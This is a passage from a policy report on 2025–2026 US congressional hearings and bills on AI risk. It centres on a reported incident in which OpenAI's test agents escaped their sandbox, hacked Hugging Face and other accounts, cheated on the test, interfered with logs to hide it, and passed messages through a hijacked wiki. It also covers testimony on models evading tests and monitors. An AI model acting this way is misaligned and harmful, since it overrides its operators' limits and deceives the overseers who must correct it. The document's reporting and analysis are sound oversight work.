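Frazier and Richards drew opposite conclusions from the same danger, and neither discussed loss of control. Hammond gave the most detailed warning, at a hearing with no university witness. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), he said that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months, and that OpenAI's newest model could do work that took a human engineer two hours and 17 minutes. If the trend continued, he said, within about eight to 14 months agents would complete tasks that take a person a full working day. He also warned that AI might soon do AI research better than any person and help build its own successors.

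Kiley made a similar point to a panel that included two legal scholars and no computer scientist. He said that once AI could improve itself, the country might get only one chance to ensure that it benefited humanity, and that this was a reason not to leave the matter to fifty separate state experiments. He did not ask the witnesses a question, and none of them responded to the point.

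## 2026: warnings of rogue AI reach Congress

At the House hearings of September 2025, a think-tank economist and a congressman gave the clearest warnings about AI that improves itself. A year later, senators questioned witnesses about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers. Professors who feared loss of control also spoke in Washington in 2026, but mainly at panels and briefings. The university witnesses at formal hearings talked about China, testing and liability.

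### January to June: China and cybersecurity

On 14 January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". One witness, Jon Finer, counts as an academic because he was a senior distinguished fellow at Yale Law School. He had also been principal deputy national security adviser from 2021 to 2025. Finer (2026) told members in *Written Statement of Jon Finer* that he had worked on national security for most of the past 17 years and was speaking in a personal capacity. The committee probably invited him for that experience, just as another committee had invited Ivo Daalder because he had been an ambassador.

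Other committees heard from think tanks and companies. On 16 April, the House committee on competition with China discussed the theft of American AI technology. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Select Committee to Hold Hearing on China’s Campaign* (2026) lists three witnesses, all from think tanks. On 4 June, a House Homeland Security subcommittee considered what frontier models and coding agents mean for cybersecurity. Its witnesses included a Google vice president, the head of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the chief executive of a security start-up, according to Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026).

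At a Senate hearing a week later, members of both parties warned that America could lose its technological lead to China unless it strengthened AI safeguards, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). In 2025, the more common argument was that rules would slow America down.

Some members were already worried about more than competition. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable on 16 April where each member spoke about their fears. One thought federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI model might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. That would be a small case of loss of control, although most people who use the term are thinking of an AI that behaves less ethically.

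### April: Sanders's panel with scientists from China

On the evening of 29 April, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, chaired a discussion at the Capitol on the existential risks of AI, which lasted about 75 minutes and which anyone could watch online. The speakers were his guests, and their remarks are not committee testimony. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance, which one of the speakers runs, calls the event a public meeting that Sanders convened. *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), an AI-written summary from Citizen Portal, presents it as testimony to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). It also gives one speaker two different names, both wrong. Sanders is the HELP committee's senior minority member,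 which may explain the confusion about the event.

Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) lists four speakers: Max Tegmark of MIT; David Krueger of the University of Montreal; Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and all four speakers thought warnings like his were not overstated. Tegmark thought the chance of civilisation collapsing was probably much higher than 20 percent if AI development stayed unregulated. According to Responsible Statecraft, Krueger said AI companies could build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people) within five years at their current pace.

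This agreement is weak evidence of what scientists in general believe, because Sanders chose the whole panel. At Schumer's forum in December 2023, which also included sceptics and investors, answers to the same question ranged from zero to double digits.

The speakers also feared different dangers. Tegmark feared machines that outperform people at every job, and suggested that anyone who doubted the danger visit the Washington zoo and notice which species is in the cages. Zeng thought present systems were already capable of catastrophe because people overestimate how much they understand. His institute had sorted AI safety threats into 94 classes, and he traced every one to human behaviour in the training data, calling AI "a mirror". If he were right, better data would remove much of the danger. But in 2023 Bengio had described to the Senate how a system could learn to seek its reward and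 take control to get it, and that danger does not depend on bad examples in the data.

Xue called talk of an AI race between the United States and China inaccurate. He thought the two countries shared an interest in safety research, and he blamed weak international rules on uncertainty about the risks and on tension between Washington and Beijing. Tegmark had met Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, and he said it made no sense to allow such products because of competition with China. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that Tegmark also told the audience about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" against uncontrolled AI, referring to the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

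Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including scientists from China. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) quotes him as replying that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists could sit down with each other. Before the two presidents met in May, Sanders asked them to let leading scientists exchange technical information and draw up "AI redlines" for dangerous behaviour, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*.

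Sanders also complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. That was unfair to Blumenthal, whose subcommittee had heard Bengio and Russell testify about the same threat in July 2023. But the Senate had passed no law in response.

### July: the Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped its control. The company had reduced their safeguards for a test of hacking ability. The models got past the barriers around the test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI later said they had also broken into at least four accounts belonging to other parties.

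House members responded within days by proposing to let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). On 30 July, Branch argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026) that the break-in had disproved the belief that existing safety practices could contain frontier AI, and called for an urgent investigation. Sam Altman had met Senator Raphael Warnock on Capitol Hill the day before.

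That same day, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI and communications networks. The advance notice, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Intelligent Networks* (2026), names an engineer from Cisco, a Nebraska state commissioner, and the head of USTelecom, which represents broadband companies. The final list, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Fischer Leads Hearing on AI in Communications Networks* (2026), adds Asad Ramzanali, who directs work on AI policy at a Vanderbilt University centre and was the only witness from a university. He had worked for members of both chambers and been chief of staff of the White House science office. He said his views were his own.

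### How Ramzanali used the incident

*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026) described the break-in as the latest in a sequence of events. From 2021, a Chinese state-sponsored group called Salt Typhoon broke into at least eight American telephone and internet carriers, mostly with stolen passwords and flaws that the carriers could have fixed. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered carriers to secure their networks, but it reversed the order that November and relied on voluntary promises instead. Around the same time, Anthropic reported that a group linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to automate most of a spying campaign against 30 targets. In the July 2026 break-in, nobody had told the attacker to attack.

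He asked the government to require carriers to strengthen their defences, a rule that would have applied to the members of USTelecom, whose president was on the same panel. He also wanted government agencies to test AI models before release to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and developers to have to address what the tests found. He wanted the tests to cover models that anyone can download, but he did not want those models banned, because they help competition, research and defence against attacks. In 2023, Bengio had wanted to restrict the release of the most capable downloadable models.

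The break-in is weak evidence for testing before release, because it happened during testing. A government examiner who saw the models only when OpenAI was ready to sell them would have been too late to prevent it. Ramzanali said that OpenAI should have watched the test more closely and could have used computers without internet access. But he presented these as the company's mistakes, and neither of his requests would have required such precautions. His call for the committee to investigate fits the incident better, because at the time, almost everything the public knew about it came from OpenAI.

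Maria Cantwell, the full committee's senior Democrat, focused her questions on the incident. She said that some people were proposing to let companies certify themselves, according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026). Ramzanali replied that the country does not accept paperwork as the answer to a serious national security danger in any other field. He argued that the government should do the testing because it already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts. He also warned against looking only at the models. Making a pathogen requires biological materials and perhaps a laboratory that takes orders online, and he thought the government should examine each of those steps.

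Cantwell asked what an international system should look like. Ramzanali called this the hardest part and offered the International Telecommunication Union as a precedent, since countries created it for a technology that crosses borders. Telephone standards need little enforcement because a country that ignores them mostly cuts itself off, but ignoring AI safety rules might give a country a lead over the others. Cantwell suggested looking at the nuclear nonproliferation treaties, which provide for inspectors.

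Most of his written testimony was about other things. He wanted the law to forbid AI developers from favouring some customers over others, as it does telegraph and telephone companies, and he wanted Congress to investigate what he considered a bubble in AI investment. He sided with Neil Richards on the division of power between Washington and the states. Federal, state and local rules have long governed cable television together, and he thought a similar arrangement could work for data centres.

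### September: a private briefing for senators

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and wrote publicly that neither company was taking AI's dangers seriously. Solender (2026) reported the reaction in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoting a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency".

Sanders, who had already introduced legislation to pause AI development, wrote to fellow senators about Coxon's post and invited them to a private briefing. Curi (2026), who saw the letter, reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that the one-hour briefing would start at four o'clock on 16 September and be open to senators of both parties. The speakers were Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who had also worked at Google; Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the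 independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak at Sanders's briefing. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with Schumer's Insight Forums, where executives had a large share of the seats. It also says that Sanders's speakers had no direct stake in the rules, but Tegmark co-founded an advocacy group that campaigns for AI rules. The article suggests that meeting in private would spare senators the cameras that had shaped the 2023 sessions. But Schumer had also kept reporters out, and Sanders's briefing left a much thinner record than the forums did, with no official list of the senators who attended.

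The public knows more about Cotra's subject than about what she told the senators. By September, researchers had found that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki for two months and used at least ten other websites to pass messages. Two outsiders found the wiki by searching the internet, and no company's monitoring system had caught it. This is a strong argument for outside scrutiny, regardless of one's views on the risk of extinction.

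Tegmark spoke to the press three days later. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reports that Tegmark believed lawmakers were finally taking the risks seriously and wanted an "FDA for AI". Marcus had asked for much the same in May 2023, and so had Tegmark that autumn. Neither man had stressed that the FDA controls clinical trials as well as sales, so a company needs its permission before it tries a new drug on people. An AI regulator with the equivalent power could have set conditions for the test that went wrong in July, which a regulator that only approves releases could not.

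### 23 September: a treaty with China

A week after the briefing, and shortly before another meeting between Trump and Xi, the California Democrat Ro Khanna led an event that *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (Revell, 2026) describes as a House hearing. Khanna was the senior Democrat on the committee on competition with China, but committee chairs, who normally call hearings, were all Republicans. The witness in Revell's report, Miriam Vogel, spoke as head of EqualAI, an organisation that promotes responsible use of AI. She wanted companies to govern AI throughout its life cycle, and cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents had grown into crises.

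Members also examined whether the United States and China could make a binding agreement on catastrophic AI risks and verify that both sides kept it. Bengio had asked for such a treaty in July 2023.

Khanna followed up with letters to three Chinese AI companies, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). He asked whether they were building AI that could improve itself, whether they could switch it off, and whether they would admit independent inspectors. They had missed a 22 September deadline to answer his earlier letter, in which he asked them to slow down alongside American companies. He took their silence as a reason for a treaty between governments, though it could also suggest that a treaty would be hard to get. Khanna also proposed that leading American and Chinese scientists work together on ways to verify an agreement, which would give university researchers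 work that Congress cannot do itself.

### 30 September: the "Rogue AI" hearing

The year's fullest public discussion of the break-in took place at a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at Blumenthal's 2023 hearings, now held the chair. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) names the five witnesses, who testified under oath:

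- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do
- Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit
- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems

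Hawley had also invited Altman, and told the hearing that Altman had declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only five days before the hearing, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. OpenAI, whose agents had caused the incident, sent nobody to answer questions in public. The day before the hearing, executives of leading AI companies had signed safety promises at the White House. Trump called the promises "morally binding".

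Painter was the first witness to give the senators detailed public figures. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with the logs. Two months earlier, Ramzanali had described the attacker as a single model.

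Bengio lacked this kind of evidence in December 2023, when he admitted that nobody had reproduced the danger in a laboratory. The evidence supports part of his argument, because the agents pursued an aim nobody had given them and deceived the people in charge. It does not show the last step, in which people can no longer stop the system, since investigators were able to study the agents afterwards. OpenAI had also deliberately lowered the models' safeguards, so the agents' behaviour is a poor guide to how often a commercial product would act this way.

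Painter called for companies to disclose more about incidents and about what frontier models can do, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents.

### Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn on losing sight of the machines

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) made the most direct argument about loss of control. He said AI now writes almost all the code at OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies are trying to automate the rest of the research. He gave them about a 50 percent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. If they do, he said, people would be like a board of directors over a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on AI-written explanations to follow what was happening. The groups of agents would be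 hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

He expected people to become worse at spotting a disobedient system, for three reasons. Models increasingly know when someone is testing them, so their good behaviour in tests reveals less. Researchers had been able to follow models' thinking by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, but he thought they were losing that ability. Models are also becoming superhuman at hacking, and so at covering their tracks. He added that the agents in the July incident had earlier received scores that looked reasonable on tests of whether they would behave as intended.

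If he is right, testing before release, the remedy most academic witnesses had agreed on since 2023, is losing its value just as Congress might adopt it. As a partial answer, Hobbhahn wanted "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers have the same access as employees and can watch a model throughout its development. He also wanted developers to keep models' reasoning readable. When Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI was from reasoning in a form people could not follow, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before. Hobbhahn said another model could be trained to translate it, but he called that approach brittle.

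Kokotajlo asked the government for much more information from AI companies and a limit on their research. He said METR had been allowed to examine only one of several incidents, for six days, and compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power on AI research and development. Cutting that to 10 percent would free 40 percent of their capacity for customers and safety work, and they would take longer to automate research.

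The second request goes further than anything Helen Toner had asked for in 2024, since it would slow the companies down whether or not a particular model failed a test. It would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector would have to separate experiments that make models more capable from those that make them safer, and many do both. Kokotajlo proposed judging the limit by whether progress towards automated research visibly slowed.

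Gaudette, the only company witness, described a more ordinary danger. In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had pointed a human attacker towards the control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. None worked, because the utility had changed its default login. He said AI was making familiar attacks faster and easier, and he asked for better information sharing and a clear federal contact for utilities under attack. These measures would help the victims of attacks, who are also his company's customers, and would require nothing of AI developers.

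### Paul Ohm on who pays

Ohm was the only university witness, and he left the question of whether AI will escape human control to the others. He told the senators how much of the problem existing law can handle. People can sue under state law for negligence or defective products, and the FTC and the states can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Ohm praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, for applying old principles to new situations.

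Criminal law fits less well. Hacking statutes usually require prosecutors to prove that a person intended to get into a computer without permission. In July, OpenAI's engineers started a test, but the agents chose the target. If nobody at the company meant to attack Hugging Face, prosecutors may be unable to prove intent. Ohm told Liu that existing law may still apply to the incident but that the courts would produce "a lot of confusing case law", and that a clear statute would be better. A legal advocacy group had just sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order against further intrusions but no money. OpenAI said the case had no merit.

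LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* gives the fullest account of Ohm's proposals. He suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that consumers could sue the developer or operator of an AI agent that carries out a cyberattack. The Act already lets some victims sue, but only over conduct that violates it, so the problem of intent applies in civil cases too. He also wanted strict liability when such an attack causes serious physical injury or death and, in Liu's account, when it damages critical infrastructure. Finally, he asked for a national privacy law, as Calo had in 2024.

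Three invented cases, of which the first is close to what happened in July, show where his proposals would matter.

| What the agents do | Obstacle under present law | What Ohm would add |
|---|---|---|
| Break into a software platform, which pays for costly repairs | Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and hacking laws usually require intent | A right to sue under the federal hacking law, if Congress extends it to businesses |
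| Shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | The family must prove carelessness or a defect, largely from the company's own files | Strict liability, so the family proves only that the attack caused the death |
| Damage a water utility's pumps, but nobody is hurt | The utility must prove carelessness or a defect | Strict liability, because the utility is critical infrastructure |

Strict liability, his strongest remedy, would therefore have covered the incident that prompted the hearing only if Congress counted Hugging Face as critical infrastructure. His narrower change to the hacking law would have mattered more. Dividing the cases this way is reasonable, since strict liability for every intrusion could make companies responsible for many trivial ones.

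Ryan Calo, another law professor, had described a similar gap in August, saying that courts would generally be unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under present law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). In the same article, Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has brought several suits against AI companies, argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law could address much of the problem. Clarkson's firm profits from such suits, but Ohm also thought existing law would settle many cases.

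Hawley was receptive. In 2023, he had asked Marcus why Congress should not simply let people sue, and now he told the hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it." Taken literally, that means strict liability for everything, but the bill he was preparing with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy would make developers liable for reckless design, which is harder to prove than negligence. Ohm's proposal was therefore stricter than Hawley's for the worst injuries.

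Marcus had answered Hawley in 2023 that lawsuits are slow. They have a further limit when the danger is loss of control. The threat of damages deters a company only up to the point of bankruptcy. Beyond that, a disaster ten times as large would cost the company no more, and after the disasters Kokotajlo described, there might be no working court to hear the case. Ohm did not dispute these limits. He said Congress could not wait years for a complete system of AI governance, and he offered rules it could adopt sooner.

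Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that by 10 October the White House was promoting lawsuits as an alternative to new regulation, while legal experts doubted that American law covers rogue agents. This made his point about gaps more pressing, because a government that relies on lawsuits needs laws that let injured people win them.

### The senators' split over China

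The senators disagreed about whether stricter rules would hand China the lead, but not along party lines. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Rick Scott of Florida agreed that the country had to stay competitive. Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who had held the hearing on the philosophy of AI in 2023, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place" for the same reason. Hawley, a Republican, wanted new rules anyway.

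Gallego questioned the premise, asking why a government that so severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Those restrictions are a good reason to expect Beijing to control how people use agents. But the argument is a weaker reply to Ernst, who was talking about whether China would slow its research, because a government can ban citizens from running rogue agents while funding laboratories to build better ones. Kokotajlo thought that slowing American companies might also slow Chinese ones. That is plausible to the extent that Chinese companies learn from American models, but it doesn't settle how much of the American lead would remain.

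Kim thought members increasingly understood that voluntary commitments would not be enough. The White House had announced a new set of them the day before. Companies calling for regulation had also asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Hawley rejected that request, saying they wanted to write all the rules themselves. OpenAI had asked Congress that month for mandatory national safety rules based on requirements it said it already met.

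### Who now warns about loss of control

In July 2023, two professors and the head of an AI company testified about loss of control of AI at a Senate hearing. The equivalent panel in 2026 had one professor, who testified about liability.

| Event | Format | Professors who warned of loss of control | Others who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2023 | Senate hearing | Bengio, Russell | Amodei, of Anthropic |
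| 29 April 2026 | Public panel | Tegmark, Krueger, Xue | Zeng, of a Beijing safety institute |
| 16 September 2026 | Private briefing | Hinton, Tegmark | Cotra, an independent investigator |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate hearing | None | Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI; Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research |

For the briefing, the table goes by its announced subject, since there is no transcript.

Former staff and evaluators have replaced the professors as witnesses, but the professors still give the warning. They gave it outside hearings partly because of party control. Sanders, who invited Hinton and Tegmark, sits with the Democrats, who were in the minority in 2026 and could not call hearings. Blumenthal could call one in 2023 because the Democrats then held the majority. Four events are too few to establish a trend, though the academic share of AI witnesses also fell in 2025.

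The other reason is access to evidence. In 2023, the argument that people could lose control of AI rested on theory, which professors were well placed to explain. By the autumn of 2026 it rested largely on what had happened inside OpenAI, where Painter's organisation had been given access. Russell's failed negotiation for a social media platform's data shows how hard it can be for a university group to get such access. A university researcher who had not seen OpenAI's logs could have added little to Painter's account.

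The new witnesses have their own weaknesses. Compulsory evaluation would bring work to organisations like Hobbhahn's, just as compulsory audits would have helped Chowdhury's in 2023. Former employees' knowledge goes out of date. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and to describe daily work there he quoted a recent public statement by one of its researchers. The evaluators also depend on the companies' permission, and OpenAI allowed METR to examine one incident for six days. The committee investigation that Ramzanali requested in July would not need permission, because a committee can subpoena records.

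## What became of the professors' proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put most of the professors' main requests into at least one bill, but Congress had passed none of the bills in the table below. It is less clear how much the professors influenced these bills.

The best evidence that testimony influenced a bill is a credit to the witness or the hearing in the bill, in its findings (opening clauses that give Congress's reasons for acting) or from its sponsors. The evidence is weaker if a sponsor heard a witness ask for a rule and later wrote a similar one without saying where it came from. Similar content alone is weaker evidence still, because companies, advocacy groups and state legislators were often proposing the same things. Testimony cannot be the source of a text that members had already drafted. Even a credit is not conclusive, because sponsors also cite famous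 scientists to win votes.

| Bill or framework | Sponsors | Main rule | Status | Best link to professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, June 2023 | Hawley, Blumenthal | AI companies lose the Section 230 defence | Lapsed January 2025 | Blumenthal credited witnesses at hearings, without names |
| Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, September 2023 | Blumenthal, Hawley | Licences from an independent oversight body | Never became a single bill | Both heard Marcus, Russell and Bengio |
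| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Romney and four other senators | Federal review of the most powerful models before release | Lapsed January 2025 | Similar content |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department | Not passed | Both heard Russell and Bengio |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Sanders | No new AI data centres until Congress passes AI laws | Not passed | Findings name Hinton and Bengio, but not for testimony |
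| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Large developers must be able to shut systems down | Not passed | Similar content |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders, Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Not passed | Sanders heard Tegmark at a panel |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, by 1 October 2026 | Hawley, Murphy | Liability for hacking by AI agents | Not passed | Hawley heard Ohm, but had already been preparing the bill |

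Committee reports often explain where a bill came from, but a committee writes one only when it sends a bill to the full chamber. The Risk Evaluation Act was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, lists no later action. PolicyRisk, a similar site, lists the AI Kill Switch Act as still in committee.

### A credit without names

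At the hearing on 25 July 2023, Blumenthal recalled that panelists at two earlier hearings had said Section 230 should not apply to AI. He said he and Hawley had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act "based on that feedback", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. This is the clearest credit any sponsor gave to a hearing.

Blumenthal did not name the panelists. In May, Marcus, Altman and Montgomery had all declined to claim that Section 230 protects AI companies, so Marcus shares any credit with OpenAI and IBM. Hawley also had his own reasons, telling the July panel that rights "don't mean anything" if people can't enforce them in court.

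In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

### From licences to tests

Blumenthal and Hawley's larger plan was the framework they published in early September 2023. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown, lists its five parts: licences from an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harm, national security and competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. According to *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a summary in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, licensed developers would have had to manage risks and undergo audits.

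Six weeks before publishing the framework, Blumenthal told the July panel which rules he thought both parties could support. They included licences for high-risk development, outside testing and audits, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, notice when AI is in use, and data access for researchers. Russell endorsed several of these minutes later, though he may already have influenced the list, because Blumenthal had read the panel's written testimony in advance. But Blumenthal said he was building on the previous hearing, where Altman had asked for licences and Montgomery had said that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. The framework therefore matches what its sponsors had heard from professors and, in part, what they had heard from companies.

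CSET also compares the framework with testimony by its executive director, who told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body to license AI software. The framework came from the Senate, so the similarity does not show that his testimony influenced it.

Russell (2023) tried to make licences sound ordinary in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, pointing out that an American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet around 50,000 new ones open every year. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but no comprehensive bill followed.

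In September 2025 he and Hawley introduced the Risk Evaluation Act, which left out licences. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI and 360 days to propose a permanent framework to Congress. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and models on request. A company that refused could not release its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Systems would not have to pass the tests, whereas Marcus, Russell and Bengio had all wanted powerful systems kept off the market until outsiders accepted that they were safe. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

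The bill is closer to the professors' testimony in the dangers it covers. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it defines an "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control and "scheming behavior", such as deceiving operators or hiding capabilities. In 2023, Bengio had described to both sponsors a system that resists being turned off, and Russell had described one that deceives people to reach its objective. By 2025, however, AI laboratories and outside testers had also published experiments on such behaviour. The opening clause of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) refers only generally to "significant risks to national security, public safety" and other interests.

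### Romney's narrower version

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for addressing extreme AI risks. It covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats from models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The senators left open whether a new agency, an existing department or a coordinating body should be in charge. That December, they and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department.

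Their focus on weapons is closer to Amodei's testimony than to any professor's. The computing threshold also had several possible sources. RAND's Jason Matheny had suggested the same figure to House members in June 2023, and President Biden had used it in his executive order that October. Romney introduced the bill two weeks before he retired and that Congress ended, too late for a committee to consider it.

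### The bills that name scientists, or heard them

Bernie Sanders introduced the Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026 and announced it with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They also cite Hinton and Bengio for a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Neither reference is to testimony before Congress. The findings' first list names Hinton and nine company founders or executives, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

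The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, names Bengio and Russell as signers of the 2023 pause letter. The bill's text does not mention Russell, Marcus, Hartzog or Ohm. The bill's supporters evidently found the professors' signatures more useful than their testimony, which is more detailed and harder to quote.

One condition for lifting the moratorium is a law requiring federal approval of AI products before release, as Marcus proposed in 2023. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, a version of Bengio's idea of putting trade pressure on countries that stay outside an agreement.

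Six months later, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

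The proposal resembles Tegmark's request at the 2023 innovation forum to withhold licences from uncontrollable AI. Tegmark had also spoken at Sanders's panel in April 2026, so Sanders, the bill's sponsor, had heard him, though not at a hearing. The private briefing with Hinton and Tegmark came 13 days after Sanders announced the bill, so it cannot have prompted the legislation. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, names no professor. It cites the July break-in and quotes the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective".

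Russell warned in his written testimony that nobody yet knew how to state a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify the "precursor" systems that might lead to them. Sanders and Casar try to do both. Their list of precursor traits includes a system's ability to deceive people, help design weapons and modify its own functions. Language models can already deceive people, and they match human performance on many tasks. Read literally, the ban could therefore cover products already on sale.

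Some AI company staff, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported their bill, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban and called for a "more measured approach". He had endorsed the Kill Switch Act in July.

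### Ohm and the Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced their bill by the day after Ohm testified, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Hawley was already preparing it when Ohm spoke, so the spoken testimony can't have changed much, although committee staff may have discussed the subject with Ohm beforehand.

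Hawley and Murphy's planned standard of reckless design overlaps with Ohm's proposal. It would help with the difficulty that nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended an attack. But a person injured by an agent would still have to show that the developer had ignored a serious risk, which Ohm's strict liability would not require for the worst harms.

### Russell's kill switch beside the Kill Switch Act

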